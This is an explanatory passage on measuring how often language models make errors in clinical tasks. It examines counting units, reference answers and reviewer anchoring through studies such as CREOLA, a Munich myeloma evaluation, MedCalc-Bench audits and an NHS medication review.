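Even with a well-chosen sample, the error rate depends on the unit counted. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* found 137 critical errors in 804 answers about hearing cases, or 17 errors per 100 answers. Some answers had more than one critical error, so 105 answers, or 13.1%, contained at least one.

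The difference is larger for long documents. In the UCSF study, reviewers found 122 errors in 100 summaries by GPT-4, but 33 of the summaries had none. An emergency physician scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, and only three errors reached 4, the level for potential permanent harm. The same review could therefore be reported as "122 errors per 100 summaries", "67% of summaries contain an error" or "three errors per 100 summaries could cause permanent harm".

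Williams and colleagues also counted errors by type. They called a false statement a "hallucination" only if the correct information was missing from the note, and an inaccuracy otherwise. Because each model wrote 100 summaries, the counts below are also percentages. Both models are now well out of date.

| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 36 | 10 |
| Hallucination | 64 | 42 |
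| Omission | 50 | 47 |
| No error of any type | 10 | 33 |

GPT-4 improved most on inaccuracies and hardly at all on omissions, a difference that a single error rate would have hidden. The team also counted errors by section of the summary. Omissions were most common in the physical examination, where 20% of GPT-4's summaries left out something relevant, followed by the history of the current illness, at 10%. Hallucinations were concentrated in the plan and in a catch-all section for other events. Many were follow-up appointments or advice on when to return, often suitable for the patient but absent from the doctor's note. When the researchers excluded these errors and the filled-in redactions, the share of error-free summaries rose from 33% to 47%.

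A clinician can use a breakdown like this to decide which parts of a summary to check first. It is less useful for comparing error rates between sections, because a long examination section has many more opportunities for error than a one-line allergy list.

Some tests count a task as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint in it. One is PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* (2026) describes. It gives models 100 tasks in a simulated records system, with 670 checkpoints in total. A model that passed 95% of checkpoints would complete only about 70% of tasks with seven checkpoints each, if its failures were independent. Counting whole tasks makes sense when one wrong step spoils the task, as when a model chooses the right drug but orders the wrong dose.

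Patients who attend every week produce far more documents than those who attend once a year, so they will dominate the error rate if reviewers sample documents. *Validation of electronic health record-based International Society on Thrombosis and Haemostasis bleeding* dealt with this in a chart review by picking one event at random for each patient with several major bleeds. However, reviewing one document per patient doesn't show how many patients experience at least one error over a year. To measure that, reviewers would have to read all of each sampled patient's documents.

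The document or the recommended action is probably the best main unit for most hospitals, because clinicians read whole summaries and act on recommendations. Counting by sentence is more useful to developers, who want to see which change to a system removed which errors.

### The CREOLA study

The largest sentence-by-sentence review, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), shows how easily the choice of unit can mislead readers. It tested ways of turning consultation transcripts into clinical notes. Its authors all worked for Tortus AI, which built CREOLA, the software in which the reviewers marked errors.

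The team used GPT-4 to produce 450 notes in 18 experiments, each with a different configuration and 25 consultations. The consultations came mostly from a public set of mock primary care appointments. Two doctors, from a pool of 50, checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked anything unsupported as a hallucination. They also marked clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note had left out. An error counted as "major" if it was clinically significant in the usual sense. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

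The reviewers found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences, or 1.47%. Of these 191, 82 were fabrications, 56 contradicted a relevant fact, 33 mixed up unrelated topics and 20 invented a cause for a condition. The reviewers graded 84 (44%) as major. The omission rate was 3.45% of the 49,590 transcript sentences. The paper's abstract gives this rate just after the 12,999 note sentences, so a reader could easily take both rates as shares of the same total.

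| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 191 | 1,712 |
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in notes | 49,590 in transcripts |
| Error rate per sentence | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major error rate per sentence | 0.65% | 0.58% |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Major hallucinations look slightly more common than major omissions per sentence, but major omissions are more than three times as common per note. The omission rate per sentence is low partly because omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcript, which is almost four times as long as the note and contains a lot of greetings and small talk that no note should include. The count per note may be too high, since a fact that doctor and patient discussed over three sentences may count as three omissions. Even so, a hospital that worried mainly about invented content would overlook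 most of the major errors in these notes. More than half of the major omissions concerned the problem that had brought the patient in.

The overall rates average 18 experiments, including configurations that the team rejected, so they do not describe any system that a hospital could use. In one experiment clinicians wrote the notes themselves, and another started from a deliberately faulty note to see whether a second pass by the model would repair it. The two best configurations did much better than the average. One produced 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, and the other produced 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. But the team chose these two after seeing the results, so some of their advantage may be luck. Williams and colleagues guarded against this by adjusting their prompt on one random set of 100 visits and measuring errors on another.

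### From sentences to notes

A major hallucination rate of 0.65% per sentence can mean a much higher rate per note, and clinicians read whole notes. The CREOLA notes averaged 29 sentences. At that rate, a sentence has a 99.35% chance of containing no major hallucination. If errors were independent, so that one in a note made another no more or less likely, the chance that a 30-sentence note contained none would be 0.9935 to the 30th power, or about 82%. The other 18% of notes would contain at least one.

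However, errors in clinical notes are rarely independent. If a model wrongly writes that a patient has stopped taking a blood thinner, it may repeat the mistake in the medication list, the assessment and the plan. A muddled transcript can also cause several unrelated mistakes in one note. This clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer notes. The 84 major hallucinations could have affected at most 84 of the 450 notes, or 19%. If there had been three per affected note, they would have affected 28 notes, or 6%. The 18% is therefore close to the maximum possible, and the true share of affected notes could be much lower. Finding the true share requires counting those notes directly.

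Errors also clustered by configuration. In the fifth experiment, GPT-4 first listed the facts in each transcript and then wrote the note from that list. Those 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations, which is 30% of the total from under 6% of the notes. The third experiment, which skipped the list, had four major hallucinations.

Clustering can also make a large number of sentences less informative than it seems. The 12,999 sentences came from 450 notes, and the team compared configurations on the same consultations, so there were far fewer than 450 separate patients. Statistical methods can widen the confidence interval to account for clustering. In Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues planned for it by choosing a sample about twice as large as they would have needed if the cases were independent.

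### HealthBench Professional

Some of the best-known test sets are so heavily enriched with difficult cases that their scores are a poor guide to error rates in use. OpenAI released one of them, HealthBench Professional, in April 2026. It consists of conversations between clinicians and a chatbot, and the model being tested writes the next reply. According to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, OpenAI selected 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates and included difficult ones at about 3.5 times their natural share. About a third of the tasks came from "red teaming", in which doctors tried to make the model fail.

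The scores are not percentages of correct answers either, because doctors wrote a list of criteria for each task, worth between −10 and +10 points each, and long replies lose points. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that OpenAI's own product for clinicians scored 59.0 and doctors with unlimited time scored 43.7. These scores do not mean that the product makes mistakes in 41% of its answers, or that doctors do in 56%, because a reply can lose points for leaving out a useful detail that would not change the patient's care.

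Reweighting can correct for part of the enrichment. *MDIA* (2026), a paper by staff of the company TietAI about their own system, gives separate results for the 269 difficult tasks and the 256 typical ones. An earlier version of the system scored 56.1 on the difficult tasks and 76.4 on the typical ones, or 66.0 overall. Difficult tasks make up 51% of the set, so an enrichment factor of 3.5 suggests that they were about 15% of the candidates. Reweighting to that share gives a score of about 73. But the candidates included red-teaming conversations, so this is not the score for ordinary use. It also measures quality rather than the rate of harmful errors.

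Before the launch, doctors also tried OpenAI's product in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. This figure is much closer to what a hospital needs than the 59.0, although it still depends on which doctors took part and how closely they checked. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reports the company's hardest tests separately from doctors' reviews of representative conversations and from automatic monitoring of real use. In the monitoring, the share of health responses with a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. OpenAI gives no starting figure, so the drop could be from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

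## Building reference answers from patient records

Once a team has chosen its cases, experts can read the records and write down the correct answers before anyone sees the model's output. Having to find each answer themselves protects them from anchoring on the model's answers. The method works better for questions with a fairly definite answer, such as when a disease first appeared, than for long summaries, because one record can have many acceptable summaries.

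*Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes every step of this work at a university hospital in Munich. Multiple myeloma is a bone marrow cancer that doctors treat over many years with successive drug combinations, so the records grow long. The team had records for 811 patients, with a median of 55 documents each.

### Question templates and written rules

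A senior haematologist (a specialist in blood diseases) and four oncologists drafted 48 question templates before anyone built the system. Twenty were simple look-ups, such as whether the patient was receiving the drug lenalidomide on a given date. Another 18 required information from several dates, such as the best response to the first treatment. The last 10 required applying a set of criteria, such as those for CAR-T therapy, which uses the patient's own modified immune cells to attack the cancer.

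Some templates also specified which evidence to use. For example, experts could use only blood tests from the previous 90 days to calculate the stage of the disease. Without this limit, one expert might use last week's test and another last year's, and they could calculate different stages even if both read the record correctly.

The team set aside ten patients for developing the system and sampled 100 of the others, balancing long and short records and older and more recent ones. It randomly assigned each patient two look-ups, two questions about several dates and one about criteria, making 500 patient-question pairs. Random assignment kept the team from choosing questions that a particular record answered neatly, but it also meant some patients got questions their records couldn't answer.

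The oncologists had to ignore anything written after the date in the question. If the remaining documents conflicted, they had to prefer the most recent. If the record did not clearly support an answer, they had to abstain. Many questions offered "not documented" as an answer separate from "no", since a record that never mentions dialysis is weaker evidence that the patient never had it than a note saying so.

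Written rules make experts more consistent, but experts who follow the same rule can all reach the same wrong answer. Suppose the rule is to follow the most recent document. A letter of 3 May lists lenalidomide among a patient's current drugs, and a clinic note of 10 May says that her doctors stopped it because of low blood counts. If the question is whether she was taking lenalidomide on 12 May, the rule gives the right answer, which is no. But if someone copied the old drug list into another letter on 11 May, the rule gives the wrong answer.

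### Two readers and an adjudicator

Two of the four oncologists reviewed each patient, without seeing each other's answers or any output from the system. They gave the same answer for 326 of the 500 pairs (65.2%). When they disagreed, the senior haematologist saw both answers and could choose one or write a new one. If only one oncologist had answered, the haematologist checked that answer against the record. Adjudication produced answers for another 143 pairs (28.6%). Both oncologists had abstained on 29 of the remaining 31 pairs (6.2%) and the haematologist abstained on the other two, so the team excluded all 31, leaving 469 pairs.

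Although the oncologists' agreement was only 65.2%, most of their disagreements were minor. In 61 of the 143 adjudicated pairs, the two answers meant the same thing or differed only in detail. In 52, one oncologist had made a mistake that would not change the patient's care. Only 12 disagreements were clinically significant. Of the remaining 18, ten came from ambiguous questions or evidence, and in eight one oncologist had abstained.

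Tighter definitions can produce much higher agreement. Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, tested models on questions from two American registries of heart procedures. Two certified abstractors, whose job is to extract such data from records, answered each question before seeing any model output. They agreed about 98% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The registries supply a written definition for every question and often a fixed list of answers. Many questions are also very easy, such as the patient's sex, so agreement on the hard ones may be lower, but the team did not record agreement by type of question.

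### Sorting the mismatches

The Munich system planned its own searches of the record and used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that the hospital could run on its own hardware. Stronger models are now available. Over ten runs, the system's answers matched the reference 79.6% of the time on average. Moll and colleagues examined the errors in the lowest-scoring run (77.8%) to avoid overstating the system's performance. In that run, 115 of the 469 answers differed from the reference at least in part.

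The senior haematologist sorted these 115 answers into six categories, counting an error as clinically significant if it would be expected to change the patient's management.

| Classification | Look-ups (200 pairs) | Several dates (179) | Criteria (90) | All (469) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant error | 14 | 12 | 7 | 33 |
| Clinically insignificant error | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| Partially correct | 1 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
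| Defensible or ambiguous | 9 | 12 | 18 | 39 |
| Mistake in the reference answer | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
| No valid answer produced | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All mismatches | 33 | 46 | 36 | 115 |

The system made clinically significant errors in 33 of 469 cases, or 7.0%. If the team had counted every mismatch with the reference answer as an error, it would have reported 115 errors, or 24.5%. In 50 of those 115 cases, the system's answer was either defensible or better than the reference.

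The mismatch rate was also a poor predictor of the rate of clinically significant errors. Mismatches rose from 16.5% of look-ups to 40% of questions about criteria, but the rate of significant errors stayed between 6.7% and 7.8% for all three kinds of question. Most of the extra mismatches on the hardest questions were defensible answers. A hospital that limited the system to look-ups because it matched the reference more often on them would not have reduced the rate of significant errors.

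To test the sorting, one of the four oncologists reclassified 46 of the 115 cases without seeing the haematologist's decisions. Agreement was fairly strong, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667 for the six categories and 0.802 when the team merged them into three levels of severity. But the small sample leaves the six-category kappa uncertain (95% interval 0.51 to 0.83), and the two reviewers worked in the same department, so they may interpret cases in similar ways.

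### Comparing the system with the experts

Moll and colleagues also compared the system's errors with the oncologists' disagreements. The system made errors, clinically significant or not, in 12.2% of its answers, while the oncologists had disagreed in a comparable way on 13.6% of pairs. But 57.8% of the system's errors were clinically significant, compared with 18.8% of the oncologists' disagreements. Of all 469 pairs, 7.0% had a clinically significant error by the system and 2.6% had a clinically significant disagreement between the oncologists.

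The similar totals make the system look closer to the experts than it was. The team measured expert disagreement before adjudication but compared the system's answers with the adjudicated reference, and acknowledges that this may favour the system. A disagreement can come from a mistake by either of two oncologists, while a system error comes from a single answer. If one oncologist was wrong in each of the 64 disagreements, the oncologists made 64 errors in 938 answers, or 6.8%, which is little more than half the system's rate. For clinically significant errors, the same calculation gives 1.3% for an oncologist, compared with 7.0% for the system.

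The comparison is also biased in the experts' favour. When both oncologists made the same mistake, their shared answer became the reference and no disagreement revealed it. This may explain some of the 11 reference mistakes found later. Even if both oncologists had made all 11, their error rate would rise only to 9.2%, so the system probably made more errors than an individual expert.

The same problem affects other comparisons with human agreement. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) reports that the best model scored 0.81 on Dutch melanoma reports, where agreement between human readers was 0.76. The higher score does not show that the model was more accurate than a reader.

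The Munich comparison also relies heavily on one person. The senior haematologist drafted the questions, settled the 143 adjudicated pairs and later classified the system's errors, without formal blinding to how well the system had performed. When the system contradicted an answer the haematologist had settled, classifying this as a mistake in the reference meant admitting an error, which could have inflated the system's error rate. But the haematologist also helped to design the study and might have hoped the system would do well, which could have made doubtful answers look defensible. The results don't show which effect was stronger. If a stricter reviewer had moved ten of the 39 defensible answers into the significant category, the rate would have been 9.2% instead of 7.0%.

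The recheck of 46 cases covers only how mismatches were classified, because no second person reviewed the adjudicated reference answers. A fairer design would have another oncologist answer the same questions from scratch. A reviewer could then mark those answers and the system's against the same reference, without knowing which answers came from the system.

### How a faulty reference distorts the error rate

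Many test sets use reference answers written by software, because expert time is expensive. *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026) audited one such set of 400 questions about 43 patients from a Boston hospital. Software had extracted facts from the patients' notes and turned them into reference answers, and a physician had corrected 54 of those answers.

Stinard, an emergency physician, reviewed 120 of the questions with two answers to each, one from a language model alone and one from a system that searched the record. Of the 241 audited entries, which included one repeat, only 44% had a fully correct reference answer and 29.5% had a wrong one. Stinard had built both the test and the search system, so the audit was not independent. However, two outside physicians reviewed a sample of 100 entries and found a higher share of defective references, between 61% and 64%.

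Faulty references can make a correct answer count as an error. The software treated "history of heart failure" as a resolved condition, but clinicians often use the phrase for a chronic condition the patient still has. A model that correctly reported heart failure would therefore be marked wrong. The scoring program was too strict on 97 of 240 answers, and faulty references caused 63% of these cases.

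Faulty reference answers can also hide real errors. Some questions asked which medicines had changed between two hospital stays, and the reference answers confused drugs given in hospital, such as intravenous antibiotics, with those the patient took home. The scoring program marked all 15 of the search system's answers to these questions as correct, but Stinard judged none of them fully correct. A doctor who relied on such an answer might continue a drug meant only for the hospital stay. Part of the error came from the scoring program, which looked for drug names without checking the comparison. Overall, the program was too lenient on 13 of the 240 answers, about 11 of them because of a faulty reference.

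False errors were therefore about seven times as common as hidden ones, but hidden errors are harder to correct. If clinicians review only the mismatches, as they did in Munich, they will notice most of the false errors but will not see a wrong answer that matches a wrong reference. All 11 reference mistakes in Munich were found because the system had given a different answer.

Nobody reclassified the 354 answers that matched, but the team checked the citations in 48 of them and found that the cited documents fully supported every answer. This is reassuring, but even if about 6% of the matching answers (roughly 20) were unsupported, a sample of 48 could still include none of them. A cited document can also support an answer that a later document contradicts. Reviewing a modest random sample of matching answers against the whole record would be a better test.

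Faulty references can also change conclusions about well-known models. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical risk scores and has reference answers that GPT-4 helped produce. At least 27% of those answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate. Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the answers. Physicians then reviewed 50 of the most disputed cases, and agreed with the original reference in 10 and the new one in 37. Grading recent leading models against the original references made their accuracy look 16 to 23 percentage points lower. The new references still disagreed with the physicians in 13 of the 50 cases, so they should not be treated as the truth either.

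A poor reference can even create an apparent benefit from AI assistance. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) found that people appeared clearly more accurate at reading 50 medical images with an AI model's help when judged against the original reference labels. The benefit was smaller and less consistent when judged against an independent radiologist's labels.

### Leaving out questions that experts cannot settle

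Teams often drop cases without a reliable reference answer. Saukkoriipi and colleagues had one oncologist label the Finnish records twice and excluded the 12.6% of answers that changed. This prevents a model from losing marks for disagreeing with a doubtful reference, but it can make the test easier than ordinary practice. The Munich team kept all 200 look-ups but dropped 21 of the 200 questions about several dates and 10 of the 100 about criteria.

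A question can be hard for a model and still have a clear answer. In the heart registries, average model accuracy fell from 96% on simple questions about drugs and events to 62% on questions about timing. A patient's arrival time, for instance, may differ between the ambulance handover, the nurse's notes and the bill. Matheson and colleagues argue that if these questions had no right answer, the two abstractors would have disagreed about them nearly as often as the model was wrong. The abstractors' overall agreement of 98% makes that unlikely, though it doesn't show that every question had a clear answer. Questions about timing and clinical interpretation made up only 17% of those analysed in detail, but 12 of the 18 on which accuracy was below 80%. A team that dropped them as too ambiguous would have removed most of the model's weakest results.

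Other questions have no answer in the record, and a good system should say so. Ye and colleagues recommend keeping such questions and making "not available" the reference answer. One question in MedCalc-Bench asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low, so any number would have been wrong. The Munich team could have done something similar with the 29 pairs on which both oncologists abstained, because agreement that the record does not support an answer is useful. Models often fail this kind of test. The registry model had instructions to decline when unsure, but it declined only 1% of questions overall and 4.9% of those about timing.

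On some questions, experts who have read the same evidence still disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that even an independent expert scores lower when the reference answers are uncertain, so a model's low score on such questions may be a poor measure of its ability. Taking a majority vote does not solve this, because it hides the difference between a narrow majority and unanimity. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, found that the ranking of models on medical images changed when they accounted for confidence in the labels. They urge teams to publish each expert's original answer. When measuring an error rate, a team could accept any answer the experts consider defensible and report results separately for agreed and disputed reference answers.

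A team that excludes questions can at least show how much they could change the error rate. The 31 excluded pairs in Munich could have contained anywhere from 0 to 31 clinically significant errors, so the rate across all 500 pairs could have been as low as 6.6% or as high as 12.8%. The upper figure is unlikely, since it assumes a clinically significant error in every excluded pair, but the published 7.0% is close to the bottom of the range.

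## Grading the answers, and what reviewers miss

Reviewers can grade a short factual answer by comparing it with the reference answer. For summaries, draft letters and treatment advice, they have to check the patient's record instead. When they overlook an error, they count the output as correct, which lowers the measured rate. If reviewers found only a third of the errors, a reported rate of 3% would mean a true rate of 9%.

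### Choosing and training reviewers

A reviewer has to know the kind of care an output concerns, including local habits. In the British medication study, the system flagged a 56-year-old woman's prescriptions for both 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg tablets of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, and advised stopping the 1.25 mg tablets. Normand and colleagues had an experienced specialist in medication safety review the advice. The woman's intended dose was 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides, so both prescriptions were correct. A reviewer who did not know that tablets are combined this way might have accepted the system's advice.

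The specialist also had no part in developing the system. Developers know the record format and how the model tends to behave, which helps them investigate the cause of an error, but they have an interest in the result.

Inexperienced reviewers may be easy to mislead. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve them.

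Seniority alone does little to ensure that reviewers catch errors, because even practising doctors miss many. A team can test its reviewers with training cases, which are outputs whose errors it already knows. Each reviewer grades the cases alone, then discusses any differences with the others. If one reviewer has marked every wrong date as clinically significant and another has marked none, the team can clarify the rule before it affects the results. The team should exclude training cases from the final count because the reviewers have already discussed them.

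### What reviewers see, and for how long

Reviewers need at least the information that the model had. Normand's specialist saw the same input as the system, a list of coded entries with no free-text notes. This was a fair test of how well the system used its input, but it could not reveal advice that conflicted with something in a letter, such as a patient's decision to stop treatment. If a hospital wants to know whether the advice is right for the patient, reviewers should have the full record. They can note separately whether the model had the relevant information.

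Reviewers should not know which model or version produced an output, or whether a person wrote it. The team can remove names and put all the texts into the same format. This blinding prevents reviewers from favouring the newer model, but it doesn't prevent anchoring, because they still see the answer.

Reviewers should grade the cases in random order. If a reviewer grades one model's outputs on Monday and another's on Friday, tiredness or a gradual change in strictness can look like a difference between the models. A reviewer who grades two outputs about the same patient also learns the record while checking the first, and may then find errors more easily in the second. The team can give the two outputs to different reviewers or vary which model's output comes first.

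Time matters as well, because a long record takes a while to search. Normand and colleagues had less than a month between fixing the system and losing access to the data, so one clinician had to review 300 patients at about 15 per working day, many with long records. A short pilot can show how long a careful review takes. Recording the time spent on each case also helps identify reviews that may need repeating, such as a run of very quick ones late in the day.

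### Checking each claim and looking for omissions

One sentence can contain several claims. Suppose a summary says, "The team stopped her apixaban on 4 June because of bleeding and restarted it at a lower dose." The reviewer has to check the drug (apixaban, a blood thinner), the date, the reason for stopping, whether the patient restarted it, and the new dose. A reviewer who finds the June entry and confirms the date may move on without noticing that she restarted at the full dose. Marking each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the record makes this less likely.

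Checking a summary's claims cannot reveal what it leaves out. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the record and look for each important item in the summary, as Asgari and colleagues had their doctors do with consultation transcripts. With a long record, it is easier to list the required items before reading the summary. A reviewer who reads the summary first may see its selection of facts as the natural one.

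### Judging the case before seeing the answer

For diagnoses and treatment advice too, reviewers can reach their own conclusion first and compare it with the model's, or they can read the model's answer and decide whether they agree. The second approach is quicker but exposes them to anchoring.

*A Novel Approach to Ovarian Cancer Diagnosis via CT Imaging* used the slower approach to evaluate GPT-4o. Three radiologists and three gynaecological cancer specialists reviewed scans of ovarian lesions, using the same basic patient information that the model had. They described four features of each scan and recorded a diagnosis before seeing the model's output, then rated how closely its descriptions matched theirs. They scored inappropriate content, missing content and the likelihood of harm separately, so omissions in an accurate report would be visible even if its overall score was good.

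A wrong answer can mislead doctors even when they know that AI makes mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (NEJM AI, April 2026) describes a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. About 70% did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

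Half of the doctors received suggestions into which the researchers had deliberately inserted errors for three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those whose suggestions had no inserted errors. The averages cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the doctors' reasoning on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about twice as large.

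The doctors in the trial were diagnosing patients and had little more than 12 minutes per case. A reviewer told to look for mistakes may be more suspicious. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a warning or a training course will protect reviewers from anchoring when the one in the trial did not.

Reviewers who answer before seeing the model's output can become attached to their own answer and mark down a defensible alternative. One solution is to lock the reviewer's first answer, then show them the model's and have them classify the difference. If the reviewer now prefers the model's answer, the protocol can require them to cite a passage from the record that supports the change. The team can then count how often reviewers changed their minds and check whether they had good reason.

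### The NHS medication study

Normand and colleagues used the quicker approach and acknowledged its risk. They could not take reference answers from the coded data because the codes gave almost no indication of whether a patient's treatment needed changing. Patients' medicines changed within three months in 30.8% of cases where a past medication review was coded as finding a problem, and in 30.2% where the code indicated no problem. Someone therefore had to judge each case.

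The team selected 300 patients from a test set of 200,000 in Cheshire and Merseyside, in three groups of 100:

- **Patients with a warning sign:** they met at least one of ten indicators of risky prescribing, such as taking an anti-inflammatory painkiller despite a peptic ulcer.
- **Similar patients without one:** they met no indicator but matched the first group on age, sex, number of prescriptions and recent contact with their practice.
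- **Other patients without one:** the system had flagged half of them as needing a change in treatment and had left the other half unflagged.

The team excluded 23 patients with poor data, leaving 277. The clinician looked at each patient's record alongside the system's output and judged whether each issue the system raised was correct, whether it had missed any, and whether its proposed intervention was right.

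| Clinician's judgement | Patients |
|---|---|
| Issue present; system got all issues and the intervention right | 71 |
| Issue present; all issues right, intervention partly right | 46 |
| Issue present; all issues right, intervention wrong | 4 |
| Issue present; issues only partly right | 85 |
| No issue; system raised none | 59 |
| No issue; system raised one | 12 |
| Total | 277 |

These counts give the published sensitivity of 100% (206 of 206 patients with an issue) and specificity of 83.1% (59 of 71 without one). The 46.9% of patients with a fully correct output are the 71 in the first row and the 59 whom the system correctly did not flag. Among the 85 patients with partly correct issues, the system raised both real and false issues for 57. For the other 28, every issue it raised was real, but it missed at least one other.

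The team also used the third group to estimate performance in the wider population, by reweighting the flagged and unflagged patients to match their shares of that population. Estimated specificity rose to 92.3%, and sensitivity stayed at 100%.

The team identified 178 separate failures. An experienced clinician graded each on the WHO harm scale by the likely outcome if someone followed the system's recommendation without checking it. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5% and moderate harm in 7.5%. One failure could have caused severe harm. The system advised immediately stopping verapamil, a heart drug, in a patient with heart failure, without finding out that the patient needed it to control an irregular heartbeat. The clinician expected no deaths from any of the failures.

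These percentages match 71, 64, 11 and 1 out of 147, which is also the number of patients whose output was not fully correct. They do not correspond to whole numbers out of 178. If each patient received one grade, 12 of the 277 patients (4.3%) had an output that could lead to moderate or severe harm. Including mild harm raises the total to 76 patients, or 27%.

### Whether reruns can measure anchoring

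In 265 of the 277 cases (95.7%), the clinician agreed with the system about whether the patient had any issue. Normand and colleagues suspected that this figure was inflated because the clinician had seen the system's output, and tried to estimate the effect by running the system ten times per patient. The system gave the same result 96.4% of the time for patients it had originally flagged, but only 62.9% of the time for those it had not.

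They applied the first rate to the 206 patients with an issue and the second to the 71 without one:

(206 × 0.964) + (71 × 0.629) = 198.6 + 44.7 = 243.3

This is 87.8% of 277. The team treated it as an upper limit on the system's accuracy and described the extra 7.9 percentage points of agreement as the minimum effect of anchoring.

The idea behind the calculation is sound. If the clinician had judged every patient independently, a new run of the system should agree with those judgements about as often as the original run did. A large drop in agreement would suggest that the judgements depended on the output the clinician had seen. But the team did not report how often the new runs agreed with the clinician, and its estimate depends on assumptions that may be wrong.

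The 62.9% rate should apply only to 59 of the 71 patients without an issue, because the system had originally flagged the other 12. At the published rates, a new run would leave an average of 37.1 of those 59 unflagged again and drop the flag for only 0.4 of the 12. With this correction, the expected agreement falls to 236.1 patients, or 85.2%, and the apparent anchoring effect rises to 10.4 points.

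The calculation may overstate the gap, because it treats false alarms as no less likely to recur than correct flags, and false alarms may well recur less often. The published rates imply that a new run would drop about 8 of the original 218 flags. If all 8 were false alarms, the expected agreement would be 90.6% and the gap would shrink to about 5 points.

The 62.9% rate may also come from an unrepresentative set of patients. If the original run was typical, a new run should gain about as many flags as it loses. The published rates imply that a new run would lose 8 flags and gain 22 across all 277 patients, but lose 6 and gain 6 across the 182 patients in the first two groups. This suggests that the rates come from those two groups, which had more complex patients and only 15 unflagged ones. The paper's figures on how much the system's scores varied between runs also cover 190 patients, not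 277. Within the first two groups, the gap could be as large as 6 points, or could disappear if the dropped flags were all false alarms.

So the 7.9 points are not a minimum, and the reruns are consistent with a lot of anchoring or none. The clinician rejected 12 flags and found extra issues in at least 28 patients, so they did not simply accept the system's output. But they found no issues in the 59 unflagged patients. If an independent reviewer had found issues in five of them, the system's sensitivity would have been 97.6% instead of 100%.

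A direct test of anchoring would randomly assign patients to two forms of review. In one, the clinician records a judgement before seeing the output, and in the other, the clinician sees the output from the start. If clinicians find errors in 60% of outputs with the first form and 50% with the second, the difference is an estimate of how many errors they miss because of anchoring. Even about 50 patients reviewed in the first way could reveal a large effect, though not a small one.

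### How often clinicians overlook errors

Simulations suggest that clinicians can miss most of the errors in text they are checking. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026. Junior clinicians worked through simulated encounters using medical information from GPT-4o. They detected only 15.8% of its hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians detected none. They did not detect more when the stakes were higher, so an evaluator cannot assume that the missed errors are mostly trivial.

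Experienced doctors did better in a different simulation, but still missed most errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written draft reply. Four drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the physicians missed an average of two-thirds of the faulty drafts. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the error, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. Clinicians' trust in a system is therefore poor evidence that they catch its mistakes.

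The two detection rates, about 16% and 33%, come from different tasks and kinds of error, so comparing them does not show how much experience helps. Both are too low for an evaluator to assume that a clinician's approval means an output is correct.

### Ordinary use and dedicated grading

A grader would probably find more errors than the physicians in the message simulation did, because those physicians were answering patients, while a grader only looks for mistakes, with the record open and a list of things to check. But a treating clinician who has talked to the patient may recognise a false statement that a grader could not confirm or rule out from the written record.

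Live pilots also differ from simulations. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the AI drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. Researchers often measure how much text clinicians change, but frequent editing shows only that clinicians are reading the drafts, not that they are removing the errors.

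*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial in a children's emergency department. Researchers analysed 117 discharges, 58 of which used drafts from a language model. Clinicians edited 48 of these drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. An invented statement may stand out to a doctor who has just seen the child, but a wrong expansion is easier to miss because it replaces a real entry with a plausible phrase.

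Reviewers judged none of the discrepancies in the 117 final physician-facing records to be seriously consequential. This is reassuring about the errors that remained, but with only 58 model-drafted documents, the study could easily have missed serious errors occurring at a rate of a few per cent.

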